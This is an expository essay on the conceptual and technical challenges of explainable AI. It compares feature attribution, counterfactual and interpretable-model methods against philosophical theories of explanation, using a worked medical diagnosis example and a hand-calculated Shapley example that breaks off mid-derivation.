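# Conceptual and technical challenges in explainable AI

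## What explainable AI tries to do, and the two problems it faces

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a given output. It is needed because many of the most accurate systems are too complex for anyone to follow. A single output may depend on millions of numbers that no person chose. Researchers have built many methods for explaining such systems, but they disagree about what the methods should provide.

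Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, gives an example from medicine. A model trained on large amounts of biomedical data diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and the diagnosis puzzles both him and his doctor. The treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous, so they ask why the model made this diagnosis. The company that licenses the software replies that they should accept the diagnosis because the model is very accurate.

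Accuracy is limited assurance, because a model can be right for irrelevant reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a model to sort online newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, yet it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Jack's model could also be accurate for reasons unrelated to his health.

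### Models, predictions and what needs explaining

The developers built Jack's model with supervised learning. They start with past cases for which they know some features, such as the patient's age and heart rate, and the value of a target, here whether the patient had the disease. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs match the known targets as closely as possible. The developers check the result on cases they kept out of training. The finished model takes a new patient's features and predicts the target.

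Nothing in this procedure makes the model track causes. Watson describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care would have put people in danger.

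We can ask what a model does with its inputs, or what process in the world produced the data. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a loan applicant, who might ask "why did the system deny me credit" or "why am I not credit-worthy". The applicant probably wants answers to both questions, and may not notice that they are different.

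Philosophers of science call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. If someone asks why a window shattered, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock that hit the window is the explanans. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) applies these terms to machine learning. In Jack's case, the explanandum is a single prediction. The explanans could be his own features, the model's parameters, the training data or the training procedure, and each choice gives a different kind of explanation. Most XAI methods set training aside and work out how the finished model's output depends on its input. When people cannot understand the model by inspecting it, this is called a post-hoc explanation.

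### The main families of method

Watson supposes that heart rate decided Jack's case. On that supposition, the main methods would give him roughly the following.

| Method | How it works | What Jack would get |
|---|---|---|
| Local linear approximation (LIME) | Runs the model on many altered copies of Jack's record and fits a short weighted sum of features to the outputs, with the closest copies counting most | A few features with weights, for instance heart rate for the diagnosis and normal temperature against it |
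| SHAP | Divides the gap between the model's average output and its output for Jack among the features, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory | A score for every feature, with the largest for heart rate |
| Gradient methods | Calculate how fast the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount | The features to which his prediction is most sensitive |
| Counterfactual explanation | Searches for a small change to the input that would change the output | A statement that with a lower heart rate he would not have received the diagnosis |
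| A model simple enough to read | Uses a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a short sum in place of the complex model | The model itself, including the rule that applied to him |

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are all forms of feature attribution, which scores features by their importance to an output. However, each method defines importance differently. As Martens and colleagues point out, a feature may count as important because it has the steepest gradient, the largest approximate Shapley value or the largest coefficient in a simple stand-in model. Heart rate ranks first in the table only because the example is built that way. With a real model, the three scores can rank different features first.

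Jack's doctor therefore has to choose a method before getting an answer, and can choose badly. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) treats this problem as structural, because techniques answer different questions and a user may select one that cannot answer theirs. The choice can also look like a mere engineering detail. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) argues that small technical changes to a method may bring in quite different assumptions about what an explanation is.

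A readable model avoids some of this because it doesn't have to be approximated. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using such models instead of post-hoc explanations. Räz agrees that they are preferable where they predict equally well, and cites results suggesting that they often do on tabular data, where each column has a plain meaning. Jack's record may well be data of that kind. Readable models are much harder to find for images and text.

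### The conceptual problem and the technical problem

Räz divides the problems facing interpretability research into "conceptual problems", such as saying what it means to understand something about a model, and "technical problems", such as devising methods that provide that understanding. For explainable AI, the conceptual problem is to say what an explanation of an AI system is, what it explains, for whom, and when it is correct. The technical problem is to build a method that produces such an explanation without using too many resources, and to check that it does.

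Räz lists the two problems without ranking them, but in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) accept that generating explanations is technically difficult and think the lack of agreement about the word is the bigger problem. They call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's name for a word into which people pack many meanings. When a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, for example, a developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to hear that the car was avoiding a death, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that serves one of them may be useless to the others. In medicine, they say, engineers need material for debugging, doctors need the relevant factors and comparisons with other patients, and patients need help weighing risks and deciding what to do.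 Jack and his doctor should therefore not necessarily get the same explanation of the same prediction.

The argument's examples show that "explanation" covers several different things worth having. They don't show that the technical difficulties are smaller, because researchers could settle exactly what explanation Jack is owed and still be unable to compute it.

The field's early history includes a case of the reverse, in which the computing was easy. MYCIN, a 1970s system that advised doctors on infections, used rules written by experts. When it asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the program's current goal and the rule that made the question relevant, or HOW to see the rules behind an earlier conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe this component in detail in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper. The component proved disappointing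 when Clancey tried to use it to teach medical students. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight, and MYCIN could print the rule but had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can blacken permanent teeth. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, based on a 1983 article, says the project had lacked a "crisp characterization of what we expected an explanation to convey". Later systems based on machine learning lacked even printable rules. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, attributes the problem of explainability partly to AI's success, because the newer and more effective models build their own internal representations. DARPA's program started in May 2017. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*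 that eleven teams worked on explainable models and interfaces, and one team studied the nature of explanation.

Later research has shown the same tendency. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed new methods, while 11% gave a formal definition of what explainability was supposed to achieve. These percentages are rough because a language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25.

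Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used XAI methods, and the results suggest that the field has not settled on a good definition that many methods could share. About 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and about 24% had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. Ease of implementation or good documentation guided the choice of method for 53%, and rigorous research backing for 29%. Even so, roughly three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, though the researchers acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

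Moshkovitz and colleagues think XAI can't put off definitions, even though deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it. They argue that deep learning researchers could use predictive accuracy to see which methods were improving, while XAI researchers have no comparable signal. This seems right, because without some account of what a good explanation is, a researcher can't tell whether a new method is better or just different. But it is still unclear how complete that account has to be. For a narrow task, such as finding a fault in a model, researchers may recognize success easily enough without a general theory.

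### One question, two challenges

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, try to pin down what current methods can do by starting from users' questions. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter has marked an email as spam, and list seven things she might ask. Then they cross off the questions that XAI methods do not address:

- What distinguishes spam from normal email is a question about the world, and the methods explain models.
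- Why the filter marked this email as spam, and how the filter works, call for an account of how developers chose the data and trained the filter. The methods ignore this.
- Whether the filter works like Alice's old one, and why it disagrees with her, have trivial answers for complex models. Two such models hardly ever work in the same way, and nobody should expect one to reason as Alice does.
- What separates spam from other mail in the training data is a question that the methods address only by way of the one question left.

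That question is how the filter distinguishes spam from other mail. More generally, the question is how to represent a model "as a simple function that uses interpreted attributes". Interpreted attributes are properties that people can understand and discuss, such as the domain of an email's sender.

Jack asks why the model made this diagnosis. Renftle and colleagues rule out such questions because, they argue, a proper answer includes the model's history. Räz accepts the question, since he counts explaining one output by the trained model alone as a legitimate type of explanation, and the usual one in XAI. Both agree on what the methods compute but disagree on whether it answers a "why" question. Better methods would not resolve this disagreement because it is conceptual.

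Two challenges follow from the question that is left. The challenge of approximation is to find a simple function that behaves like the complex model. Simpler functions generally match it less well, and LIME's formula shows the trade-off openly. For a model f and a case x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f, πₓ gives more weight to inputs near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. Finding the minimum is a technical matter, but someone also has to decide what counts as complex and how much error is tolerable, and these decisions depend on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features at a constant K, and note that K could be as large as the user can handle. Renftle and colleagues therefore call approximation "both a technical and a conceptual challenge". They add that complexity has no universal definition and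 can be measured by the number of steps in a computation or the length of the longest path through a decision tree.

The challenge of translation is to turn the quantities a model uses into interpreted attributes. If a spam filter uses a single bit that records whether an email contains the word "money", translation is trivial. If it uses a statistical summary of the text that happens to correlate with the presence of that word, someone has to discover the connection. Sometimes no human term fits. Heart rate needs no translation for Jack, but a model that worked from the raw trace of his heartbeat might respond to a shape in the signal that cardiologists have no name for. Ribeiro and colleagues give a simple example of failure, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Highlighting patches of the image can't reveal this, because the tone is not in any one patch. Translation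 has received less attention than approximation, according to Renftle and colleagues, and doing both at once remains an open challenge. Translation also has a conceptual side, because an internet address means something to a system administrator but nothing to most people who receive email.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Because the two problems mix like this, the kind of evidence matters. Philosophical analysis can clarify what would make an explanation of Jack's diagnosis correct, but it can't establish whether any program produces one. A calculation on a model small enough to work through by hand comes close to isolating the conceptual problem, because every number is exact and any disagreement between two methods comes from their definitions. Theorems can show that no method can meet a certain set of demands, but a critic can always reply that the demands were the wrong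 ones.

Computational tests mainly measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes. These tests need a measure of accuracy, and choosing one raises the conceptual problem again. Experiments with people can show whether explanations help with a task. If the explanations do not help, the method may have computed the wrong thing, or it may have correctly computed something nobody needed. Experiments can also reflect plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful.

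Language models and the law both make the distinction harder to maintain, for different reasons. A language model can easily write a fluent explanation of its own answer, but checking that explanation is hard. A court or regulator has to decide what someone in Jack's position is owed, whether or not philosophers have agreed on what an explanation is.

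## Philosophical analysis of what counts as an explanation

Jack and his doctor ask why the model made its diagnosis. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of question since the 1940s and have several theories of what a good answer contains. None is generally accepted, and the leading theories lead to different conclusions about Jack's case.

### Deducing the diagnosis from laws

The modern debate starts with Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by deducing it from true premises. At least one premise must be a law that the deduction needs. For example, we might explain why a steel bearing starts moving across a flat table by citing the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close.

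Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply this account to neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain one result, they would list the weight on every connection, the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and the numbers that make up the image. The result then follows by arithmetic. The company could do the same for Jack by listing his record and every parameter of its model, then working through the calculation.

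Erasmus and colleagues say that an explanation can be too complex for anyone to take in and still be an explanation. Suppose we replace one law in a deduction with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it. The conclusion still follows, so the deduction is still an explanation by Hempel's standard, although it is much harder to read. They conclude that adding complexity makes the explanation of a thing harder to understand but never makes the thing less explainable.

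One of Páez's two objections in *Axe the X in XAI* is that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one particular artifact. This contrast is less clear than it seems, because earlier in the chapter Páez compares a trained model to a law of nature, on the grounds that the model covers infinitely many possible inputs.

The other objection is that nobody can verify which weights produced the output, since many settings of the weights would predict equally well. The training data may not single out one setting, but the developers of Jack's model don't need to infer its weights from the data, because they have them in a file. Jack and his doctor can't see the file because of how the model is licensed.

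Hempel's account also has an older problem, which doesn't depend on either of Páez's points. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Buijsman (2022) points out in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* that if an algorithm calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the shadow does explain the algorithm's output. Explanations of a model have to follow the direction in which the model computes, which may be the reverse of the direction of causes in the world.

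Among existing methods, a readable model comes closest to meeting Hempel's requirements. A short list of rules, together with Jack's record, entails his diagnosis. LIME's simple function usually doesn't meet the requirement of truth because it only approximates the model, and a list of SHAP scores for one patient doesn't state a law.

Hempel also allowed explanations in which a statistical law makes the event very probable. Erasmus and colleagues use this kind of explanation to show why a network is accurate, citing its training procedure and data. Páez replies that they have switched from explaining one prediction to explaining a success rate. Saying that a reliable model was likely to be right adds nothing to saying that it is reliable, and the company's answer to Jack has the same defect.

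### What would have changed the diagnosis

In James Woodward's interventionist account (2003), an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different, rather than deducing the outcome. An intervention on a variable X changes X without affecting the outcome Y by any other route. Such interventions are often hard to arrange in the world, but with a model it can be as simple as editing one number in an input record and running the model again.

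For Woodward, an explanation of why Y has the value y consists of a generalization G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X actually has the value x. It must meet three conditions:

1. The explanation and the statement of what happened are true, or approximately true.
2. According to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
3. Some intervention would change X from x to a different value x′, and G correctly gives the resulting value y′, which differs from y.

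Suppose Jack's heart rate is 120 and, for patients otherwise like him, the model diagnoses the disease if and only if the heart rate is above 110. This rule gives the right output for Jack and correctly implies that he would not have received the diagnosis if his heart rate had been 100. It therefore meets all three conditions.

Buijsman turns the account into a test for explanations of AI. For a black box b and an actual input X₁, G must satisfy

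G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε

where ε is the error we are willing to accept. There must also be at least one other input X₂ for which

G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε and b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁)

If an explanation must show how a model's output depends on its inputs, decision trees and sets of rules that imitate a black box can qualify, because different branches or rules lead to different outputs. Rankings of feature importance do not qualify, and neither do saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Both show which inputs matter but not how the output depends on them.

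A single counterfactual also fails as an explanation, because it contains no generalization. Buijsman compares two counterfactuals about a window broken by a baseball. The first is that the window would have survived if the ball had been slower. We find this helpful because we can supply the rule that glass breaks above a certain speed. The second is that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped before reaching it. This is equally true, but it helps only someone who already knows the physics. If the company tells Jack that a lower heart rate would have spared him, he has to guess the rule and may guess wrong.

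The LORE method, which gives a rule and some counterfactuals, falls just short of providing an explanation. For example, it might report that a bank's model refuses a loan to a clerk under 26 with no car and an income of 800, but would approve it if the income were above 900. The applicant still doesn't know whether the model would approve the loan at an income between 800 and 900.

Buijsman objects that LIME and SHAP don't let users choose what to compare the output with. This objection seems to apply less clearly to LIME, because the weighted sum it fits is itself a generalization. If the sum is accurate for both Jack and a nearby record that gets a different output, it meets Woodward's conditions. A doctor who sees only a bar chart of the weights doesn't get the benefit of this generalization.

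Useless explanations can also easily meet these conditions. A table of every possible input with its output would meet them, but it would be no more readable than the list of weights. Buijsman therefore adds a standard of depth, by which explanations are better if they are more accurate, cover more cases or use more abstract variables. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it saw something red" is a better explanation than "it saw something scarlet". But a variable can be too abstract. If we defined "something stimulating" as a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain, using it would cover even more pecking but explain less.

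Causes may also be the wrong thing to look for inside a model. Páez rejects the older causal theories for networks because numbers, rather than physical influences, pass between the units. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman points out that most philosophers of XAI have borrowed theories of scientific explanation and set aside the mathematical nature of the models. That mathematical nature is a bigger problem for theories that require a physical process than for Woodward's, which requires only a fact about what the output would be if the input changed. But in *Explainable AI and causal understanding*, Baron (2023) cites a systematic review that found it unclear whether counterfactual explanations give causal understanding.

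### This diagnosis rather than what?

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that when we ask why something happened, we usually mean why it happened rather than something else. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. This may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate.

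Jack probably wants to know why the model diagnosed a disease rather than finding him healthy. His doctor may want to know why it chose this disease rather than a common one with similar signs. A high heart rate could explain the diagnosis to Jack but would not help the doctor if both diseases raise it. A counterfactual method suits this contrastive account of explanation as long as the user can name the alternative outcome. SHAP compares the model's output for Jack with its average output, which may not be the comparison either of them wants.

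Van Fraassen's theory is also pragmatic, in that context helps determine what counts as an answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that almost any fact could then serve as an explanation if the context made it relevant. Räz takes a middle position, in which context can settle which question Jack is asking, but once he asks which similar records would not have received the diagnosis, the answer depends only on facts about the model.

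The computer scientist Tim Miller goes further and holds that all explanations are contrastive. Buijsman largely agrees, but Räz disagrees. If a model is a short weighted sum, we can fully explain why Jack got his output by writing out the sum, without mentioning an alternative. Jack may also want to know what data the model had about him. That would partly explain the output, and it might reveal that someone had mistyped his heart rate.

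Räz adds that a contrast can hide what most needs attention. Asking how Jack's record would have to differ takes the model for granted, when perhaps the hospital should be using another one. This objection seems to count more against badly chosen contrasts than against contrasts in general, because "why this model rather than a readable one?" is also contrastive. The weighted sum is a better example for Räz's case, though Miller could reply that the sum explains the output by showing what other inputs would have produced.

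Räz also has a way of classifying explanations that doesn't depend on contrasts. He writes the type of explanans on the left of an arrow and the type of explanandum on the right:

- M → ŷ means that the trained model M explains a single output ŷ. Saliency maps are of this type, and so are most of the answers that Jack could get from current methods.
- {M, O} → F means that the model and its training procedure O together explain F, the whole pattern of outputs that the model gives across inputs. Some researchers study the phases a network goes through in training to find out why it does well on new data, and they want an explanation of this type.

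The notation helps avoid the common mistake of saying that people affected by a decision don't care about the model's inner workings. Jack may not want anyone to explain the training procedure to him, but he may want an explanation of his diagnosis that draws on it, for example if the training data contained hardly any patients like him. The training procedure would then be on the left of the arrow, not the right.

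### Starting from understanding

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes starting with what it means to understand a model, rather than with what counts as an explanation. His main reason is that scientific explanations have to be true, and he thinks true explanations of black boxes are mostly out of reach. Understanding may not require truth as strictly. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that scientists often understand things through idealized models that are literally false, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods".

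He also argues that a physicist can hope to master the best explanations in physics, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer to become a computer scientist. He adds that trust depends on more than information, because trusting an output means deciding to act on it. Jack, who faces a dangerous treatment, could reasonably refuse to rely on a model that his hospital's statistician is happy with, even if both have seen the same explanation.

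People can feel they understand something when they don't. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez addresses this worry by treating understanding as a kind of success. Someone who understands a system can use what they know, for example to say correctly what would happen if something changed, to fix the system or even to game it. This account uses Woodward's what-if questions to test the person instead of the explanation.

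On this approach, any method that enables the user to do such things can qualify. Buijsman describes a classifier that consistently focused on fingers when identifying tench. Tench are a prized catch, so nearly all the training photographs of them showed someone holding the fish. A saliency map could lead a developer to discover this, although the map alone fails Woodward's test.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) tries to turn this way of thinking into a definition that engineers can use. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of an explanandum, in a context and with a goal. That person represents a target group, such as the owners of a smart coffee machine or the people who repair it. An earlier definition, by Köhl and colleagues, required the information to make any representative of the group understand.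 Requiring only a contribution to understanding suits a conversation in which understanding builds up over several answers.

It is also easier, perhaps too easy, to satisfy. The basic definition doesn't rule out false information that happens to help, and Leue and colleagues later propose adding correctness. The definition also includes no way to tell whether anyone has understood, so a developer who adopts it would still need a test of the kind Páez suggests.

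### Whether networks already have explanations

Erasmus and colleagues think that much of this debate confuses explanation with understanding. In their view, the company already has an explanation of Jack's diagnosis, but he and his doctor lack understanding. Interpretation is the separate task of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can be total or partial, global or local, and can either approximate the original explanation or keep its structure. LIME would count as a local, approximate interpretation.

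Páez answers that their thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, since something always did, and false if it means that someone can always state truthfully what produced it. His case for calling it false depends heavily on the claim that nobody can verify the weights, which is doubtful for a company running its own model on its own computers. So the thesis probably survives his objection, but it doesn't help Jack much, since everyone in this dispute agrees that millions of weights would be useless to him.

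The disagreement matters more for the interpretations. Erasmus and colleagues hold that something is an explanation only if it accurately maps onto the world, but an approximate interpretation is somewhat inaccurate by design. They therefore have to say either that LIME's output isn't an explanation or that an explanation can be partly wrong. The second option seems more sensible, and Woodward's first condition already allows it, but it requires a limit on how wrong an explanation can be.

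Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, suggest a way to avoid arguing over whether each XAI output counts as an explanation. They hold that these outputs are typically not explanations on their own, but can help people reach one when combined with background knowledge and further research. They also think researchers should make the outputs testable, as they would any scientific explanation. In Jack's case, if a method indicates that heart rate was the deciding factor, the company should be able to say what observation would show this to be wrong.

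Pluralists doubt that there is a single notion of explanation. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by whether they are mechanistic or social and whether they are particular or general, and then assigns existing methods to the four resulting categories. Räz is also a pluralist, but he hopes that there is a fairly small set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a small set of acceptable answers. He admits that nobody has identified these sets yet. He also warns that fitting a method to a philosophical theory doesn't prove that the method explains well, because philosophers disagree about which theory is right. This applies to Hempel's theory in particular, since some arguments that meet all its conditions are poor explanations.

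### Whether the black box problem is overrated

Krishnan, a philosopher, questions whether we need to settle what counts as an explanation. She argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so we can't check whether a technical definition of them is correct. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified belief in the outputs or protection from discrimination. If there are other ways to get these things, the black box problem is less important than most people think.

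Krishnan has a good case on discrimination, because an auditor can compare a model's outcomes for different groups and examine the training data without knowing how the model computes its outputs. Buijsman accepts this, though he notes that such checks may not catch every problem in practice.

He is less convinced about individual outputs. A good track record might justify belief in an output, as reliabilists in epistemology hold, but a model with a good record can still do badly on unusual cases like Jack's. Software can flag Jack as unlike the training data, but that doesn't show his doctor whether the model handled his case sensibly or made a gross mistake. When a model and a person disagree, Krishnan suggests finding out which features each of them used. That helps if they used different features. But if Jack's doctor and the model both relied on heart rate and reached opposite conclusions,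 the doctor needs to know how the model used it.

Buijsman concedes that it is partly an empirical matter whether people catch more mistakes when they know why a model gave an output. If they don't, Krishnan's position becomes much stronger. Even if Buijsman is right, Krishnan's argument is a useful check on vague demands for interpretability, because it makes people say what they want interpretability for. Erasmus and colleagues accept that there are other ways to deal with opacity, but don't think this is a reason to give up on defining the terms.

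### The case for abandoning post-hoc explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, argues that post-hoc explanation is incoherent as a way of giving users appropriate trust in complex models. The researchers don't object to readable models, or to developers using post-hoc explanation tools for debugging.

They argue that XAI can't offer explanations that are both truthful and useful. Deep explanations faithfully follow the model's actual computation but overload their intended users, while superficial ones are easy to follow but leave out or distort what the model does.

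Part of this follows from how Afroogh and colleagues define their terms. They say that if a simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not have been a black box. Post-hoc explanations of black boxes are therefore, by definition, unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Rudin, whom Páez quotes, had argued similarly that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary.

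But an explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. Suppose the company tells Jack that his diagnosis would have been different if his heart rate had been 100 and everything else had stayed the same. If that is what the model does, the statement is exactly true, and so faithful to the model, and it is short enough for Jack to follow. It is still incomplete, and Buijsman's point about guessing the rule still applies. The dilemma is much stronger against methods that claim to summarize the whole model, or a whole region of inputs, in a simple formula.

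Following Elgin, Páez defends idealization. He argues that not being entirely faithful to the model isn't a flaw in an explanatory device, because the device can still give people indirect access to facts they could not otherwise grasp. Räz points out that idealizations are standard practice in science, but he asks that people at least label them. He notes that the labels often disappear when others repeat the result.

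This reply works only if users have some idea of where the idealization becomes inaccurate. An engineer who ignores air resistance knows roughly when it starts to matter, but Jack's doctor does not know when LIME's weighted sum stops matching the model. Afroogh and colleagues add that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the model's decision boundary, where a small change would flip the output. Those are often the cases where people most want an explanation. The defense of idealization is therefore sound in principle, but each method needs an estimate of its error, and producing one is a technical problem.

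Afroogh and colleagues also offer a more formal paradox. If a proxy model explains the black box completely, nobody needs the proxy. If it doesn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then perhaps a fourth, and so on forever. The second half of this argument is weak. Buijsman answers a similar regress argument by pointing out that some explanations describe part of a model's behavior correctly, and that we can know they do. The company can check the claim about Jack's heart rate without a third model, just by changing the number and running the black box again.

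#### Two confusions and five assumptions

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that the field makes two conceptual confusions. One is between levels of explanation, which they divide into algorithmic, psychological and observable behavior. Methods produce explanations at the algorithmic level, but users read them as if they described someone's reasons. People make similar mistakes about themselves, such as saying that they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the real cause was which hand they favor.

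The other confusion is between correlation and causation. If LIME highlights age in a loan decision, the applicant may conclude that age affects creditworthiness, which LIME can't show. Rudin had made the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), and Afroogh and colleagues are right to warn against drawing this conclusion about the world. But they also say that LIME only points to a possible statistical association, which understates what it shows about the model. LIME alters the model's inputs, so it estimates the effects of interventions in roughly Woodward's sense.

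Finally, they list five assumptions that they attribute to XAI and consider false:

- Explanations of the algorithm are always necessary or beneficial for trust.
- AI systems reason in ways that resemble human reasoning.
- Both people and AI systems form knowledge largely by computing over data. The paper replies that people learn mainly by communicating.
- XAI can produce reliable knowledge without continuing input from human experts.
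- Explanations lead users to trust a system to the right degree.

The first and last are claims about users, and Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments against both. Their wording makes the first easy to refute, since few people would defend "always". It is less clear that the field depends on the other three. Someone can fit a weighted sum to a model's outputs without believing that the model reasons like a person, or that people learn by processing data. Some researchers may believe these things, but their methods would work equally well or badly if they didn't.

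#### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations for users with certification by qualified experts, who would test how well AI systems perform. Users would rely on certified systems as patients rely on acetaminophen, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully knowing how it works. Researchers would still study the inner workings of models, but for scientific understanding rather than to give users explanations.

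This proposal helps Jack if a laboratory test can confirm the disease. He should then have the test, which would do more for him than any list of feature weights. Where no such test exists, certification gives him little new information, because the company has already told him that its model is very accurate.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. Buijsman discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. Buijsman replies that a doctor who prescribes aspirin can still explain the decision, for instance that it has worked for patients with the same symptoms. Jack's model is closer to the doctor than to the aspirin, and we do ask doctors for their reasons.

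Medical history also shows how a verified treatment can fail when nobody knows why it works. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy, which the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment in the eighteenth century could be cured with lemons. The British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration, yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Suppliers had boiled the juice, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, and nobody knew that this mattered. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. A hospital that relies on a certified model could have the same problem if its patients or its heart rate monitor changed in a way nobody thought to test. Experts could retest the model after every change, but without some explanation they would have to guess which changes matter.

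Arguments like these can establish that Jack's question, "Why did the model give me this diagnosis?", is ambiguous. He may want a rule that the model follows, a comparison with some other diagnosis, or whatever would help him decide about the treatment, and a good answer to one of these questions may be a poor answer to another. But philosophical analysis cannot establish how often patients mistake one kind of answer for another, or how often that mistake harms them.

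## One prediction worked through under different definitions

When two methods explain Jack's diagnosis differently, they may measure different things, or one explanation may be a poor approximation. If the model has only two inputs, we can rule out poor approximation by calculating both explanations by hand.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a problem that is small enough for this. In a version with whole numbers, a disease signal Y is +1 in patients who have a disease and −1 in patients who don't. An instrument measures the signal with an error X2, which is also +1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the disease. The reading is X1 = Y − X2. The laboratory measures the error separately, so the model receives both X1 and X2. There are four kinds of patient, all equally common:

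| Disease signal Y | Instrument error X2 | Reading X1 = Y − X2 | Model output f = X1 + X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The best model adds the two features, which cancels the error, so the diagnosis is always right. A model with only the reading could be right for at most three quarters of patients, because a reading of 0 is equally common with and without the disease. A model with only the error could do no better than a coin toss.

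X2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but improves prediction by correcting another feature. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a more familiar example, in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes both raise the reading. Breakfast alone doesn't help predict whether the patient has diabetes, but a model that also has breakfast as an input can allow for its effect on the reading.

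A patient has X1 = 0 and X2 = 1. The model outputs 1, correctly diagnosing the disease. How much did each feature contribute?

### Two ways to leave a feature out

SHAP divides the gap between this output, 1, and the average output, 0. It needs to know what output to expect when only some of the features are known. We can write v(1) for the expected output when we know only X1, v(2) when we know only X2, v(1,2) when we know both and v(∅) when we know neither. We could learn the two features in either order, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders:

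φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

φ₂ = ½[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(1)]

Two of these quantities are easy, since v(∅) = 0 and v(1,2) = 1. The other two are harder because the model can't run with a feature missing, so we fill in typical values for that feature and average the results. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares two ways of doing this.

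The marginal way is to draw the missing feature from all patients, whatever the value of the known feature.

- If we know that X1 = 0, then X2 is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is +1 or −1, so v(1) = 0.
- If we know that X2 = 1, then X1 is 0 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and −2 a quarter of the time. The outputs are 1, 3 and −1, so v(2) = ½(1) + ¼(3) + ¼(−1) = 1.

The marginal scores are therefore

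φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

The conditional way is to draw the missing feature only from patients who share the known value.

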